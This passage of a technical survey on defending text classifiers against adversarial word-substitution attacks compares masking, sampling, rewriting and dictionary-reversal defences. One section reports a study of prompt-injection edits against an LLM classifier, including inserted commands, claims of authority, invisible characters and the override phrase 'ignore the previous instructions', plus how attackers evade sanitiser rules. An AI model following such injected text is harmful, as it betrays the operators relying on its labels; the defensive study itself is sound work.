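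Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found that some programs for detecting adversarial texts depend on this closeness. The programs mostly caught texts for which the classifier's two most likely classes had similar probabilities, and missed those for which one class was far ahead. To test this, Yin and colleagues made attacks continue after the label had flipped until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached 90%. They then tried a detector that simply flags texts on which the classifier is unsure, set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. It caught 64.0% of TextFooler's normal attacks on film-review sentences and 31.2% of the extended ones. ("Deciding whether a text has been attacked" discusses detectors that hold up better.)

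The extra edits did little visible damage to the texts. Human raters gave the normal attacks 3.96 out of 5 for preserving the meaning of the sentences, and the extended attacks 3.90. An attacker who expects a defence may therefore have good reason to continue past the first wrong label, although this takes more queries.

Attacks with other stopping rules do not leave the same trace. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), a study of image classifiers, found that adversarial images were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images. Many image attacks run for a set number of steps instead of stopping at the first error, which would explain the greater distance. In Khan and P's experiment, the inserted material takes effect all at once. When edits from one held-out group succeeded against the undefended model, the median confidence in the attacker's option was 97%.

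If the attacker stops at the first wrong label, reversing one substitution can be enough to correct it. In the toy review, putting back either "brilliant" or "warm" restores the label "positive". This is likely for real classifiers too, because the undoing step leaves only substitutions that the attack seemed to need. If the attacker instead continued to 90% confidence by also replacing "sharp" with "cutting" (−0.6) and "slow" with "sluggish" (−1.5), the total would be −2.4, and the defender would have to reverse at least two substitutions to bring it above zero. The received text does not show whether the attacker stopped at the first wrong label or continued.

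## Repairing a text with a fixed number of edits

A defender who does not know how many words an attacker replaced, if any, can apply the same amount of editing to every text. The simplest method is to hide some words at random, in the hope that they include the attacker's. A masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to guess missing words from their context, can then fill the gaps. The hard part is choosing how many words to hide.

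### How many words to hide

Take a text of n = 40 words, about the length of an AG News item, in which the attacker has replaced d = 4. The defender hides m words at random. The chance that all four replaced words are among them is

C(n − d, m − d) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With m = 12 this comes to (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 0.5%. The chance of missing all four is C(n − d, m) / C(n, m), or 22%, so the defender hides at least one of them 78% of the time.

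| Words hidden | Innocent words lost, on average | At least one replaced word hidden | At least two hidden | All four hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 of 36 | 78% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18 of 36 | 95% | 70% | 5.3% |
| 36 | 32.4 of 36 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 64% |

The defender has to hide 34 of the 40 words to have a better than even chance of removing all four altered ones. If nobody attacked the text, all the hidden words are original.

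The number of replaced words also varies widely between texts. Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) show two news items attacked with TextFooler in *Adversarial Text Purification*. The attack replaced four words in a 17-word item about an e-mail scam and 19 in a 47-word item about consumer prices. A defender who hides 30% of the words would hide 14 in the second item, leaving at least five of the replaced words in place.

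Hiding all of the attacker's words may be unnecessary, because an attacker who stops at the first wrong label leaves the text close to the decision boundary. Suppose the defender makes 11 copies of the 40-word text, hides a different random 12 words in each, fills the gaps with harmless words and takes a majority vote. If removing one of the attacker's words corrects the label, each copy is right 78% of the time and the vote is right 98% of the time. If the defender has to remove two, each copy is right only 35% of the time and the vote 14%. These figures assume that hiding the other words does no damage. Voting therefore helps a lot or makes things worse, depending on how far past the boundary the attacker went, which the defender cannot see.

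### Masking and refilling

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, built the best-known defence of this kind. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes it as the forerunner of later methods that remove noise from text. It works as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the incoming text.
2. In each copy, hide some words at random and insert extra gaps between others.
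3. Let BERT fill all the gaps.
4. Classify the ten refilled copies and average their confidence scores.

In the main version, a single BERT model both fills the gaps and classifies the result. The researchers trained it to withstand small changes to its internal word representations. The attack program could query the whole defended system. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "candidates" is the number of substitutes TextFooler may consider for each word.

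| Texts | Classifier | Clean | 12 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews, 220 words on average | BERT alone | 94.1 | 20.4 | 2.8 |
| | with masking and refilling | 93.0 | 81.5 | 51.0 |
| AG News items, 40 words on average | BERT alone | 92.0 | 32.8 | 19.4 |
| | with masking and refilling | 90.6 | 61.5 | 34.9 |

The toy review shows why a program without access to the true label can still help the defender. The attacker replaced "warm" with "cosy" because it lowered the total more than "tender" or "mild" did. With "brainy" still in the text, replacing "cosy" with any of the other three words makes the label "positive". Because the attacker chose an extreme word, most alternatives are better for the defender, and a word picked only to suit the sentence will often be one of them.

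Recovering the label this way leaves much of the text unrestored. In one of Li, Song and Qiu's examples, a reviewer calls himself "an avid consumer of new technology" and the attack changes "avid" to "amateur", among many other edits. All four repaired copies they print still contain "amateur". The classifier gave each copy the correct label with 76% to 81% confidence, so the attack failed.

Refilling hidden words in a single copy of the text barely improves accuracy under attack. In a test on 100 IMDb reviews with 12 candidates per word, BERT alone kept 10% accuracy. One copy with hidden words refilled gave 11%, one copy with inserted gaps as well gave 20%, and several copies with averaged scores gave 72%. The special training added another 14 points. A single copy may do poorly partly because a random repair sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Accuracy on unattacked text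 was only 87% with one copy that used both refilled words and inserted gaps, and an attacker who submits hundreds of versions of a text needs only one such error.

### Short texts and longer candidate lists

A short text has fewer unaltered words to offset the altered ones, and it gives the language model less intact context. In the consumer-prices item, TextFooler changed "interest rate hikes" to "relevance pace hiking". A program that hides only "relevance" has to predict the missing word from "pace hiking" and is unlikely to recover "interest".

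Length probably doesn't fully explain the lower AG News figures, since the two collections also differ in topic and number of classes. Long texts also give the attacker more words to choose from. Gietz and Kalita (2024) later tested a similar defence in *MaskPure*. It did better on the short news items (84%) than on the long reviews (64%) when the attacker had 50 candidates, although they tested only 100 reviews.

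The effect of longer candidate lists is more consistent. TextFooler takes the nearest words in meaning first, so a list of 50 contains the list of 12, and the extra 38 words don't hurt the attacker. If the attacker can keep or replace each of four words, 12 candidates per word allow 13^4 = 28,561 versions of the text, and 50 allow 51^4, about 6.8 million. Having more candidates can also reduce the number of edits needed. In the consumer-prices item, the attack with 50 candidates had to replace 8 words instead of 19.

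The extra candidates differ more in meaning from the original, and Li, Song and Qiu suspect that they seriously damage the text. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from reviews and news items whose true label the attack had changed.

### Hiding the vote from the attacker

MaskPure hides 30% of the words in each of 11 copies. Unlike the earlier method, it uses separate models for filling and classifying, and Gietz and Kalita trained the filler on the same kind of text as the classifier. They did no adversarial training. They also compared three ways of turning the 11 answers into one output:

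- Averaging reports the mean of the 11 sets of confidence scores.
- Vote shares report the proportion of copies that chose each class, so 8 votes out of 11 for "sports" appear as 73%.
- Winner only reports 100% for the class with the most votes and 0% for the rest.

| AG News, accuracy in percent | Clean | TextFooler, 12 candidates | TextFooler, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 95.9 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
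| Averaging | 95.6–95.9 | 63.9 | 53.5 |
| Vote shares | 95.6–96.0 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| Winner only | 95.6–95.8 | 85.8 | 84.0 |

All three versions repair the text in the same way and should usually choose the same class. The last two always do, apart from random variation, yet the winner-only version is almost 15 points more accurate with 50 candidates. The most plausible reason is that its output gives the attacker less information. TextFooler ranks words by how much the scores change, and winner-only scores do not change until the label flips.

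About 30 of the 67 points that MaskPure adds against the stronger attack therefore come from taking away some of the attacker's feedback, and have little to do with recovering the original words or label. An attack designed to use only labels, such as TextHacker, would probably erase some of this gain (discussed in "When the attacker can query the defended system"). Even with averaging, MaskPure's 53.5% is well above the 34.9% that Li, Song and Qiu reported under the same attack, which may be because MaskPure's filler is better trained.

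### Classifying random samples of the words

Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, skip the refilling. Their defence, Sample Shielding, draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of its words. It then classifies every sample and takes a majority vote. In the 40-word text with four replaced words, each sample contains 12 words. About 22% of samples contain none of the replaced words, and another 43% contain exactly one.

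They tested the defense mainly on adversarial texts made against the undefended classifier, arguing that a website would notice someone sending hundreds of near-identical queries. BERT's accuracy on texts attacked with TextFooler rose from 18.7% to 75.5% on AG News and from 1% to 74.4% on IMDb. Sampling whole sentences instead of words raised the IMDb figure to 78.1%, but reached only 29.6% on AG News, where the items have too few sentences to sample from.

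The effect of sample size is consistent with the masking calculation. In tests with an older type of network, accuracy on attacked texts was highest when each sample held 20% to 40% of the words. It dropped sharply when samples held about 60% or more, because most of them then contained too many of the attacker's words.

Sampling relies on a text making its point several times, which the attacked toy review does not do. There are 120 ways to hide three of its ten words, but if the gaps stay empty, only 29 of them turn the label back to "positive". All 29 hide "slow", a word the reviewer actually wrote. Removing "cosy" alone raises the total from −0.5 to −0.1, which is still negative, so the defender also needs to replace it with a favourable word.

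### Learned rewriting and denoising

ATINTER, the rewriting program introduced earlier, learned from examples which words to change, rather than picking them at random. Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on a training set and saved every intermediate version of each sentence along with the final one. They then trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to produce the original sentence from any of these versions.

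Against TextFooler, ATINTER reduced the attack success rate from 81.8% to 27.0% on AG News, but only from 95.2% to 76.0% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Larger rewriters did better on SST-2. Averaged over five attacks, the share of correctly labelled sentences that survived rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter T5 to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one, and accuracy on unattacked sentences hardly changed.

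ATINTER does poorly on long texts. When Li and colleagues compared it with their DiffuseDef, it kept 68.0% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News but only 25.0% on IMDb, where the texts are longer. When a rewriter has to reproduce more than 200 words, the attacker has many places to look for an edit the rewriter fails to undo, though the training could also explain the low accuracy.

DiffuseDef changes a text's hidden state instead of its words. The hidden state is the list of numbers that a classifier such as BERT computes from the text and then uses to derive the label. DiffuseDef adds a little random noise to ten copies of the hidden state, and an extra network layer, trained to predict noise, removes the noise in five steps. The classifier then labels the average of the ten results. The amount of noise and the number of steps are the same for every text.

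Li and colleagues added this to a classifier already trained with FreeLB++, an adversarial training method. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDb. Without the averaging over copies, accuracy on AG News was 64.2%.

DiffuseDef moves an attacked text only slightly closer to its original, reducing the average distance between their hidden states by about 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66. That may be enough for texts near the boundary, but here too, the defense probably works partly by making the attacker's search harder. Deleting a single word changed the scores less, which made the important words harder to find, and the average number of queries on AG News roughly doubled, from 426 to 877. DiffuseDef requires access to the classifier's internals, so a company that filters text for somebody else's classifier cannot use it.

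### What repair costs on ordinary text

How much accuracy a classifier loses to a fixed amount of editing depends heavily on the task, and the loss is small for news topics. Gietz and Kalita measured 96.2% accuracy with 30% of the words hidden and refilled, and 93.1% with 70%. They also quote results for RanMASK, which leaves the gaps empty but uses a classifier trained on texts with gaps. It classified 91.1% of news items correctly with 90% of the words hidden. Four words out of 40 are apparently often enough to tell sport from business, especially when the classifier can combine many different sets of four.

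The harm is much greater on other tasks. Gupta and colleagues compared Sample Shielding with ATINTER on unaltered texts from four collections. One of these, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Texts | Average words | BERT alone | Sample Shielding | ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 94.7% |
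| MNLI sentence pairs | 34 | 83.5% | 41.4% | 83.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 22 | 84.2% | 76.2% | 84.3% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 9 | 92.4% | 76.8% | 92.0% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on MNLI, so removing 70% of the words destroys most of the information the classifier uses. ATINTER lowers accuracy by at most half a point, because its training included unaltered sentences that it had to return unchanged. The comparison suggests that indiscriminate editing does more damage than rewriting itself.

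As with the repair of "brainy", whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Let c be the loss of accuracy on ordinary text, g the gain on attacked text and a the share of texts under attack. The defence reduces the total number of mistakes if a × g is greater than (1 − a) × c, which means that a has to exceed

c / (c + g).

The table applies this to AG News under TextFooler. The first four attacks targeted the defended system, while the last targeted the undefended classifier, which makes it easier to withstand. The accuracies under attack in the ATINTER row are calculated from attack success rates.

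| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Song and Qiu, masking and refilling | 92.0% → 90.6% | 19.4% → 34.9% | 8.3% |
| MaskPure, winner only | 95.9% → 95.6% | 16.5% → 84.0% | 0.4% |
| ATINTER | 94.9% → 94.7% | 17.3% → 69.1% | 0.4% |
| DiffuseDef, added to FreeLB++ | 95.0% → 94.8% | 54.7% → 84.5% | 0.7% |
| Sample Shielding | 99.6% → 94.5% | 18.7% → 75.5% | 8.2% |

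If attackers wrote 2% of the incoming items, the first and last defences would cause more mistakes than they prevented. The small percentages are rough, because a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points is only two or three items in a thousand. The 99.6% in the last row is higher than anyone else reports for BERT on this collection, so the test items may have been unusually easy for it. The formula treats all mistakes alike, but the operator of a hate-speech filter may consider a missed attack worse than a wrongly flagged post.

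### Large language models as rewriters

A large language model can rewrite a whole text without having to decide how many words to hide. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce a paraphrase of each text, a summary, and a translation into another language and back. An ordinary classifier labelled the three versions, and a vote over those labels decided the final one. On texts attacked with TextFooler, accuracy rose from 4.7% to 79.1%, compared with 24.2% for ATINTER. Accuracy on unattacked texts rose from 91.7% to 92.1%. Three small GPT-2 models trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting reached 74.0% on the attacked texts but lowered accuracy on unattacked texts to 88.8%.

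These figures probably come from SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. The caption of the results table names AG News, but the main text names SST-2, and the numbers for BERT alone and for ATINTER are close to those Gupta and colleagues published for SST-2. If so, GPT-4o did well on the kind of text that random masking and sampling handle worst. However, Jiang and colleagues made the adversarial texts to fool the undefended classifier, and nobody had tried to find wordings that would survive GPT-4o's rewriting.

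Moraffah and colleagues report similar success with GPT-3.5, but their main result says little about a real defender. Their full prompt includes the correct label and asks for a sentence that the classifier will assign to it. Their comparison of three prompts on AG News, again with texts made against the undefended classifier, is more informative:

- With the full prompt, the classifier labelled 81.3% of the rewritten texts correctly.
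- Without the instruction to correct the label, it got 78% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the method works when the label is unknown, but it is unclear whether the shortened prompt still contained it.
- With a plain request for a paraphrase, it got 52.7% right.

Only the last prompt certainly withholds the label. Its result is better than BERT's 19.4% without repair, but far below the main reported figure. The full prompt also told the model that somebody had attacked the text, so the missing label may not explain the whole difference.

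The rewritten texts are often still damaged. TextFooler had turned a "fraud squad chief" into a "deception battalion massa", and GPT-3.5 kept the phrase in its otherwise fluent version, but the classifier still labelled the text correctly. In another item, consumer prices had fallen as a rise in energy costs reversed, but in the rewritten version they fell because of "a significant increase in energy costs". That error does not affect the topic, but a similar one in a film review could change the true label.

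A rewriter that looks for tampering can find it where there is none. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) describes a language model that removes suspicious words and explains each change. In one of its examples of success, the model identified "hate" as a substitution meant to reverse the sentiment. The model may have been right, but honest reviewers also use the word. A rewriter can also simply fail to rewrite the text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), GPT-4o kept responding to a paraphrasing prompt from earlier work with a sentence about the date of its training data, so the researchers had to write a new prompt.

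### Repairing the text or classifying it directly

If a language model can rewrite an attacked review faithfully, it can presumably also classify it as positive or negative. Asking it for the label would remove the need to choose an edit budget and the risk that the weaker classifier mislabels the repaired text. It would also take less computation than asking for three rewrites. The natural baseline is therefore the same language model labelling the same attacked texts, but in their main results, Jiang and colleagues and Moraffah and colleagues compare rewriting only with other defences.

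Some indirect evidence favours direct classification. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), GPT-3.5, with no repair step, correctly labelled all of a set of unaltered SST-2 sentences and 86.3% of their attacked versions. The attacked versions came from AdvGLUE, an existing collection that was not designed to target GPT-3.5, so the test resembles the static tests of rewriting, although the attacks were different.

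Language models are less reliable when the attacker targets them. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked two open models that classified texts from instructions alone. The models returned no scores, so the attack program prompted them to rate their confidence from "lowest" to "highest" and used the replies to guide its choice of replacement words, with a limit of five per text.

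| Model | Texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% |
| | AG News | 61.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% |
| | AG News | 66.0% | 40.8% |

Changing "a refreshingly serious look" to "a blithely serious heed" made Llama 3 label a favourable sentence negative. Accuracy above 70% on SST-2 is far higher than BERT's under TextFooler, but the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. The attack on Llama 3 chose the words to replace at random and averaged only about 22 queries per sentence. Guo and colleagues' results for GPT-4o showed that a stronger attack can do much more damage.

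The AG News results also give the best reason for keeping a separate classifier. Llama 3 classified only 61.6% of the unattacked items correctly, compared with about 95% for a BERT model trained on the collection. Many news items fit two topics, and a classifier learns from labelled examples which topic this collection assigns to such items. A rewriter doesn't need to learn these labelling conventions. ATINTER, trained only on SST-2 sentences, reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 81.8% to 69.2%.

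These language models are all old, and a current one would probably be better at both rewriting and classifying. An operator with labelled examples could also train it on the same categories, leaving little reason to have it rewrite text for BERT. Rewriting makes more sense for a company that filters text for other people's classifiers, since the company may not know what the labels mean and cannot replace the classifiers with its own.

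## Reversing edits from a known list of attacks

An operator who knows which substitutions attackers favour can undo them and leave the rest of the text alone. A list of these substitutions gives the operator some of the information they lack, because it suggests which words the attacker changed and what they were before. In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues separated defences that need a list of synonyms in advance from those that do not.

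### One dictionary for attack and defence

The defence by Enhos and colleagues reverses substitutions from the same scored dictionary that their attack applies. They give the replacement of a word w with another word w′ the score

C + L + F − S ± ε.

- C is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the true label.
- L estimates how much the new word itself contributes to the error, using a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's answers on many altered versions of the text.
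- F is the number of times this substitution has flipped a label, divided by the number of times the attack has replaced w with anything.
- S is a penalty for changing the meaning. (The printed formula for S has the opposite sign, probably by mistake.)
- ε is a reward or penalty that depends on how the substitution does in later attacks.

In the toy example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" lowers the confidence from 89% to 67%, so C is 0.22. If the attack had replaced "brilliant" 50 times and "brainy" had flipped the label in 10 of those cases, F would be 0.2. Calculating C requires the true label, which the researchers had for the reviews they practised on. The dictionary therefore stores label feedback from earlier texts.

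The attacker can query the classifier with the original review to choose between the dictionary's two parts, positive-to-negative and negative-to-positive, but the defender cannot. If the classifier labels a review negative and the defender knows that an attack succeeded, the attacker must have used the positive-to-negative part. But the label alone does not show that an attack took place, because an unaltered negative review gets the same label. Enhos and colleagues do not describe choosing a direction in their defence, which looks for listed substitutions in the text and reverses them.

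### How much damage a reversal can do

As the honest review showed, reversing a substitution can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. To see how often this might happen, Enhos and colleagues reversed every substitution in each part of the dictionary and compared the results with both parts. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of different entries across both. It ranged from 4.16% to 6.35%. The overlap between reversed positive-to-negative substitutions and the negative-to-positive list, which is the comparison that matters for honest negative reviews, was 5.37%.

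If each list has 1,000 entries, an index of 5.37% means that they share 102 (102/1,898), so about 10% of reversals, rather than 5.37%, appear on the harmful list. The true share of harmful reversals could be higher, because the researchers built the dictionary by attacking reviews that contained frequent words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that several attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. A dictionary built from frequent words will therefore contain few substitutions that start from a word like "brainy", whether or not they are harmful.

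### The vote and the tie rule

The defence first corrects the spelling to counter attacks that alter characters. If it then finds several possible reversals, it makes several versions of the text, prioritising the substitutions with the highest scores. The classifier labels each version and the text as received, and the defence uses the majority label.

Suppose the toy dictionary records that attackers replace "brilliant" and "clever" with "brainy", and "warm" with "cosy". The table shows these replacements reversed one at a time in the attacked review and in the honest negative one from earlier, "A brainy film, flat in places and slow".

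| Version | Attacked review | Honest review |
|---|---|---|
| As received | −0.5, negative | −1.1, negative |
| "brainy" → "brilliant" | +0.9, positive | +0.3, positive |
| "brainy" → "clever" | +0.1, positive | −0.5, negative |
| "cosy" → "warm" | +0.7, positive | does not apply |
| Result of the vote | positive, 3 to 1 | negative, 2 to 1 |

The vote gets both reviews right, whereas always changing "brainy" to "brilliant" got the honest one wrong. But if the dictionary also listed "superb" (+1.3) as a word that attackers replace with "brainy", the honest review would have two votes for each label. In a tie, the defence reverses the classifier's original answer, on the grounds that an attack is more likely when there are several possible reversals, so it would label the honest review "positive".

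With two classes, this rule improves accuracy only if the classifier's original answer is wrong in more than half of the tied cases. That may be true in an experiment where every text is an attack, but it is much less likely on a review site where attacks are rare. The rule also has no direct equivalent for tasks such as sorting news into four topics, where each label has three alternatives.

### Results against five attacks

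Enhos and colleagues tested the defence on IMDb reviews with the BERT classifier they had attacked. They report the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For positive reviews, precision is the share of "positive" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of positive reviews that the classifier labels "positive".

The table compares the dictionary defence with three others. FGWS, the method from the study of word frequencies, replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning. RDE is a statistical method that uses no list of substitutions, and FreeLB is a form of adversarial training.

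| Attack | Source of its synonyms | Dictionary | FGWS | RDE | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word vectors adjusted for synonyms | 97.4 | 90.6 | 93.5 | 88.4 |
| TextBugger | general word vectors, plus character changes | 95.4 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| BertAttack | BERT's guesses from context | 92.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 72.4 |
| PWWS | WordNet, a lexical database | 88.4 | 82.3 | 88.8 | 77.3 |
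| *Clean accuracy* | | 91.9% | 90.2% | 88.0% | 89.9% |

The defence reached an F1 of 99.4 against the researchers' own attack, which draws on the same dictionary. It did nearly as well against TextFooler because they had used a modified version of that attack to compile the dictionary. Against the other three attacks, it was never more than 0.4 points ahead of RDE, and it was 0.4 behind on PWWS. The dictionary therefore helped mainly against attacks whose edits it recorded. Its 3.9-point lead over RDE on clean text is more substantial.

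The defended classifier seems to do better on reviews attacked with TextFooler (F1 of 97.4) than on ordinary ones (91.9% accuracy). The two measures should be close when the classes are about equally common. A likely explanation is that the attacked test set leaves out reviews the classifier got wrong before the attack. The defence also treats every review as attacked, which is correct only for the attacked set.

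On a test set containing only successful attacks, a program that reversed every one of the classifier's answers would score 100%, but it would get nearly all ordinary reviews wrong. The dictionary defence does much better than that on ordinary reviews, but the results do not include the undefended classifier's accuracy on them, so it is unclear exactly how much accuracy the defence loses.

All these tests are static evaluations, in which the attack programs never had to get past the defence. An attacker who had the dictionary could choose unlisted substitutes, or add listed words to distort the vote.

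### Recovering the label without the original words

Enhos and colleagues also measured how much of the original text their defence recovers. The dictionary defence changed 22.1% of the attacker's words to a valid word ("perturbations caught"), and 78.7% of those changes restored the exact word the attacker had replaced ("perturbations reverted to original"). FGWS changed 68.9% of the attacker's words to a valid word, and 42.0% of those changes restored the original.

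Enhos and colleagues present the 78.7% as progress in recovering the original input, but multiplying the two measures gives a less favorable result. The table applies these rates to 100 of the attacker's words.

| Outcome | Dictionary | FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| Original word restored | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Changed to some other word | 4.7 | 40.0 |
| Left in place | 77.9 | 31.1 |

FGWS restores more of the original words than the dictionary defence, but a smaller share of its changes are correct. The dictionary defence had the higher F1 against all four attacks in the comparison, so restoring more of the text does not guarantee recovering more labels.

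Much of this is probably because the attack stops at the first wrong label, so reversing one or two edits can be enough to undo it. The dictionary prioritizes the substitutions that have changed the classifier's output most in the past, whereas FGWS chooses words by rarity, and many of the rare words may have had little effect on the label. The unrestored 78% would matter more if the attacker continued until the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label.

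Restoring the text matters to a moderator who wants to see what a user originally wrote, and to a company that passes repaired messages on to other people. Both would also care how many of the author's own words the defence changed by mistake, but neither measure shows this. Researchers can compute the two measures only because they kept the originals, which an operator would not have for incoming texts.

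### A dictionary made for another classifier

The most useful evidence on what the dictionary can replace comes from a test by Enhos and colleagues on two older kinds of neural network, WordCNN and WordRNN. They defended each network with its own dictionary, with the other network's dictionary and with BERT's.

| Classifier | Dictionary made for | Clean accuracy | F1 under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
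| WordCNN | WordCNN | 90.46% | 95.51 |
| | WordRNN | 72.47% | 78.63 |
| | BERT | 62.34% | 73.66 |
| WordRNN | WordRNN | 90.96% | 97.51 |
| | WordCNN | 77.16% | 85.49 |
| | BERT | 65.01% | 78.57 |

With BERT's dictionary, WordCNN misclassified more than a third of ordinary reviews, where guessing would misclassify about half. Reversing listed substitutions is therefore not safe in general, although it did little harm when the researchers had collected the substitutions from the classifier they were defending.

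They attribute the failure to differences in which substitutions affect each network most. That explains why the defence missed attacks, but it explains less clearly why accuracy on ordinary reviews fell so much. Reversals that leave BERT's prediction unchanged may well change WordCNN's, and the tie rule would turn some of those disagreements into errors.

The same BERT dictionary transferred easily as an attack. It succeeded on 96.77% of reviews against WordCNN and 96.40% against WordRNN, with averages of 35 and 34 queries, compared with 98.51% and 29 queries against BERT itself. When a substitution that worked on BERT failed on WordCNN, the attacker could see the failure and try the next one. The defender had the same unsuitable dictionary but couldn't tell which reversals were wrong. These older networks are also easier to fool than BERT, which explains part of the difference between attacker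 and defender.

An operator can avoid the problem by building a dictionary for their own classifier. Enhos and colleagues estimate that scoring about 250,000 substitutions takes less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor. A company that filters text for other people's classifiers would need a separate dictionary for each classifier, and permission to send each one a very large number of queries.

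### Attacks that are not on the list

The tests of the dictionary defence don't cleanly separate known attacks from new ones, because different attacks share many synonyms. Khan and P separate the two better in their study of Laya, though they use inserted text and character tricks instead of word substitutions. They finalised the sanitiser's code before they had results for the held-out edits, which are called "new" below.

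The sanitiser follows a short list of rules:

- It removes zero-width spaces, which are invisible characters that break up a word for the model but not for a reader.
- It changes Cyrillic lookalike letters inside Latin words back to Latin ones.
- It reduces a word repeated three times to a single copy.
- It deletes any sentence that matches a list of suspicious phrases, such as "ignore the previous instructions" or "the correct label".

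Khan and P wrote a second version with the full list of attack types in mind, though before they had any results. It removes all invisible formatting characters, converts more kinds of lookalike letters and deletes sentences that combine the name of an option with a claim about the answer. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, against the version of Laya they had trained further. For attacks that insert commands or claims, success means that the model chooses the attacker's option. For character changes and neutral filler, it means that the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

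| Type of edit | No sanitiser | Fixed version | Version written with all types in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: commands and stated labels | 22.9 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Known: character noise and neutral filler | 17.5 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| New: commands, fake replies and claims of authority | 36.8 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| New: invisible and unusual characters | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| New: disguised commands | 15.5 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
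| New: long filler, with or without option names | 21.6 | 21.4 | 26.6 |

The fixed version reduced the success of known commands and stated labels by 72%, but reduced the success of new sentences by only 27%. With the original Laya model, the reductions were 82% and 26%. A sentence such as "our senior reviewer has confirmed the label" has the same purpose as a direct command but contains none of the listed phrases. Even among known attacks, the sanitiser was much less effective against noise and filler.

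Knowing the new types in advance raised the reduction for new sentences from 27% to 58%, and for new character tricks from 32% to 96%. The 96% also reflects the benefit of a broader rule that removes every invisible formatting character. The known attacks included zero-width spaces, and the new ones included soft hyphens and other invisible characters. The rule deals with most of these without listing each one. An equally broad rule for persuasive sentences is harder to write, and the second version did worse than the fixed one on disguised commands and long filler.

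Advance knowledge also limited an attacker who could try many edits. The best of 34 new edits for each item succeeded 54.0% of the time against the second version, compared with 84.2% against the fixed one. These figures may overstate how well both sanitisers work, because Khan and P designed all the attacks before writing the rules, and someone else's attacks could differ more from the known ones.

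Neither version changed the further-trained model's overall accuracy on the 566 unaltered items. Accuracy on unaltered items is easier to preserve when reversing inserted text than when reversing synonyms. Deleting an inserted sentence leaves the original intact, and few honest messages tell a classifier to ignore its instructions, but honest reviewers do use the word "brainy". However, the Laya items are synthetic, and a real message could quote a suspicious phrase, such as when reporting an attack.

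The same known attacks were much more useful as training examples. When Khan and P trained Laya on altered items with their correct labels, the new sentences succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% against a model trained on unaltered copies. The success rate of new character tricks and neutral filler fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. The model apparently learned to ignore sentences that name an option, even in wordings it had never seen, whereas the sanitiser could recognise only the phrases in its rules. But a company that only filters the input cannot retrain the model.

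### Choosing replacements with the classifier's feedback

A repair program can also search for replacements that are not in any dictionary of attacks. It starts with a text that a detector has flagged and ranks the words by how suspicious they look. For each word, it collects alternatives from a thesaurus, word vectors and a masked language model. It prioritizes alternatives that lower the classifier's confidence in its current label, fit the meaning and are common in ordinary text. The program stops when the label changes and the detector no longer flags the text. If it runs out of replacements first, it sends the text to a human.

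Suppose such a program examines "cosy" in the attacked toy review, where the classifier's confidence in "negative" is 62%. Replacing the word with "mild" lowers this to 48%, "tender" to 38% and "warm" to 33%. The program uses "warm", and the label correctly changes to "positive". The program is running the attacker's greedy search against the classifier's current answer, so the defender now has feedback on every edit and a rule for when to stop.

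The feedback is useful only if the classifier's current answer is wrong. In the honest review, the program would count the change from "brainy" to "brilliant" as a successful repair, so the detector has to keep that review out of the search or still flag it afterwards. When a text goes to a human instead, that person can supply the true label the program lacks.

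## Using the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label

A defender can also edit a text known to be adversarial until its label changes, as Morimoto and colleagues do with images. The defender doesn't need to find the words the attacker replaced, because any edit that moves the text back across the decision boundary may be enough.

The attacked toy review, "A brainy and cosy film, sharp in places but slow", has a total of −0.5. If "measured" has a weight of +0.1, replacing "slow" (−0.7) with "measured" raises the total to +0.3 and changes the label to "positive", which is correct. The attacker had not changed "slow", so the repair recovers the label but leaves the text further from the original, with three changed words instead of two.

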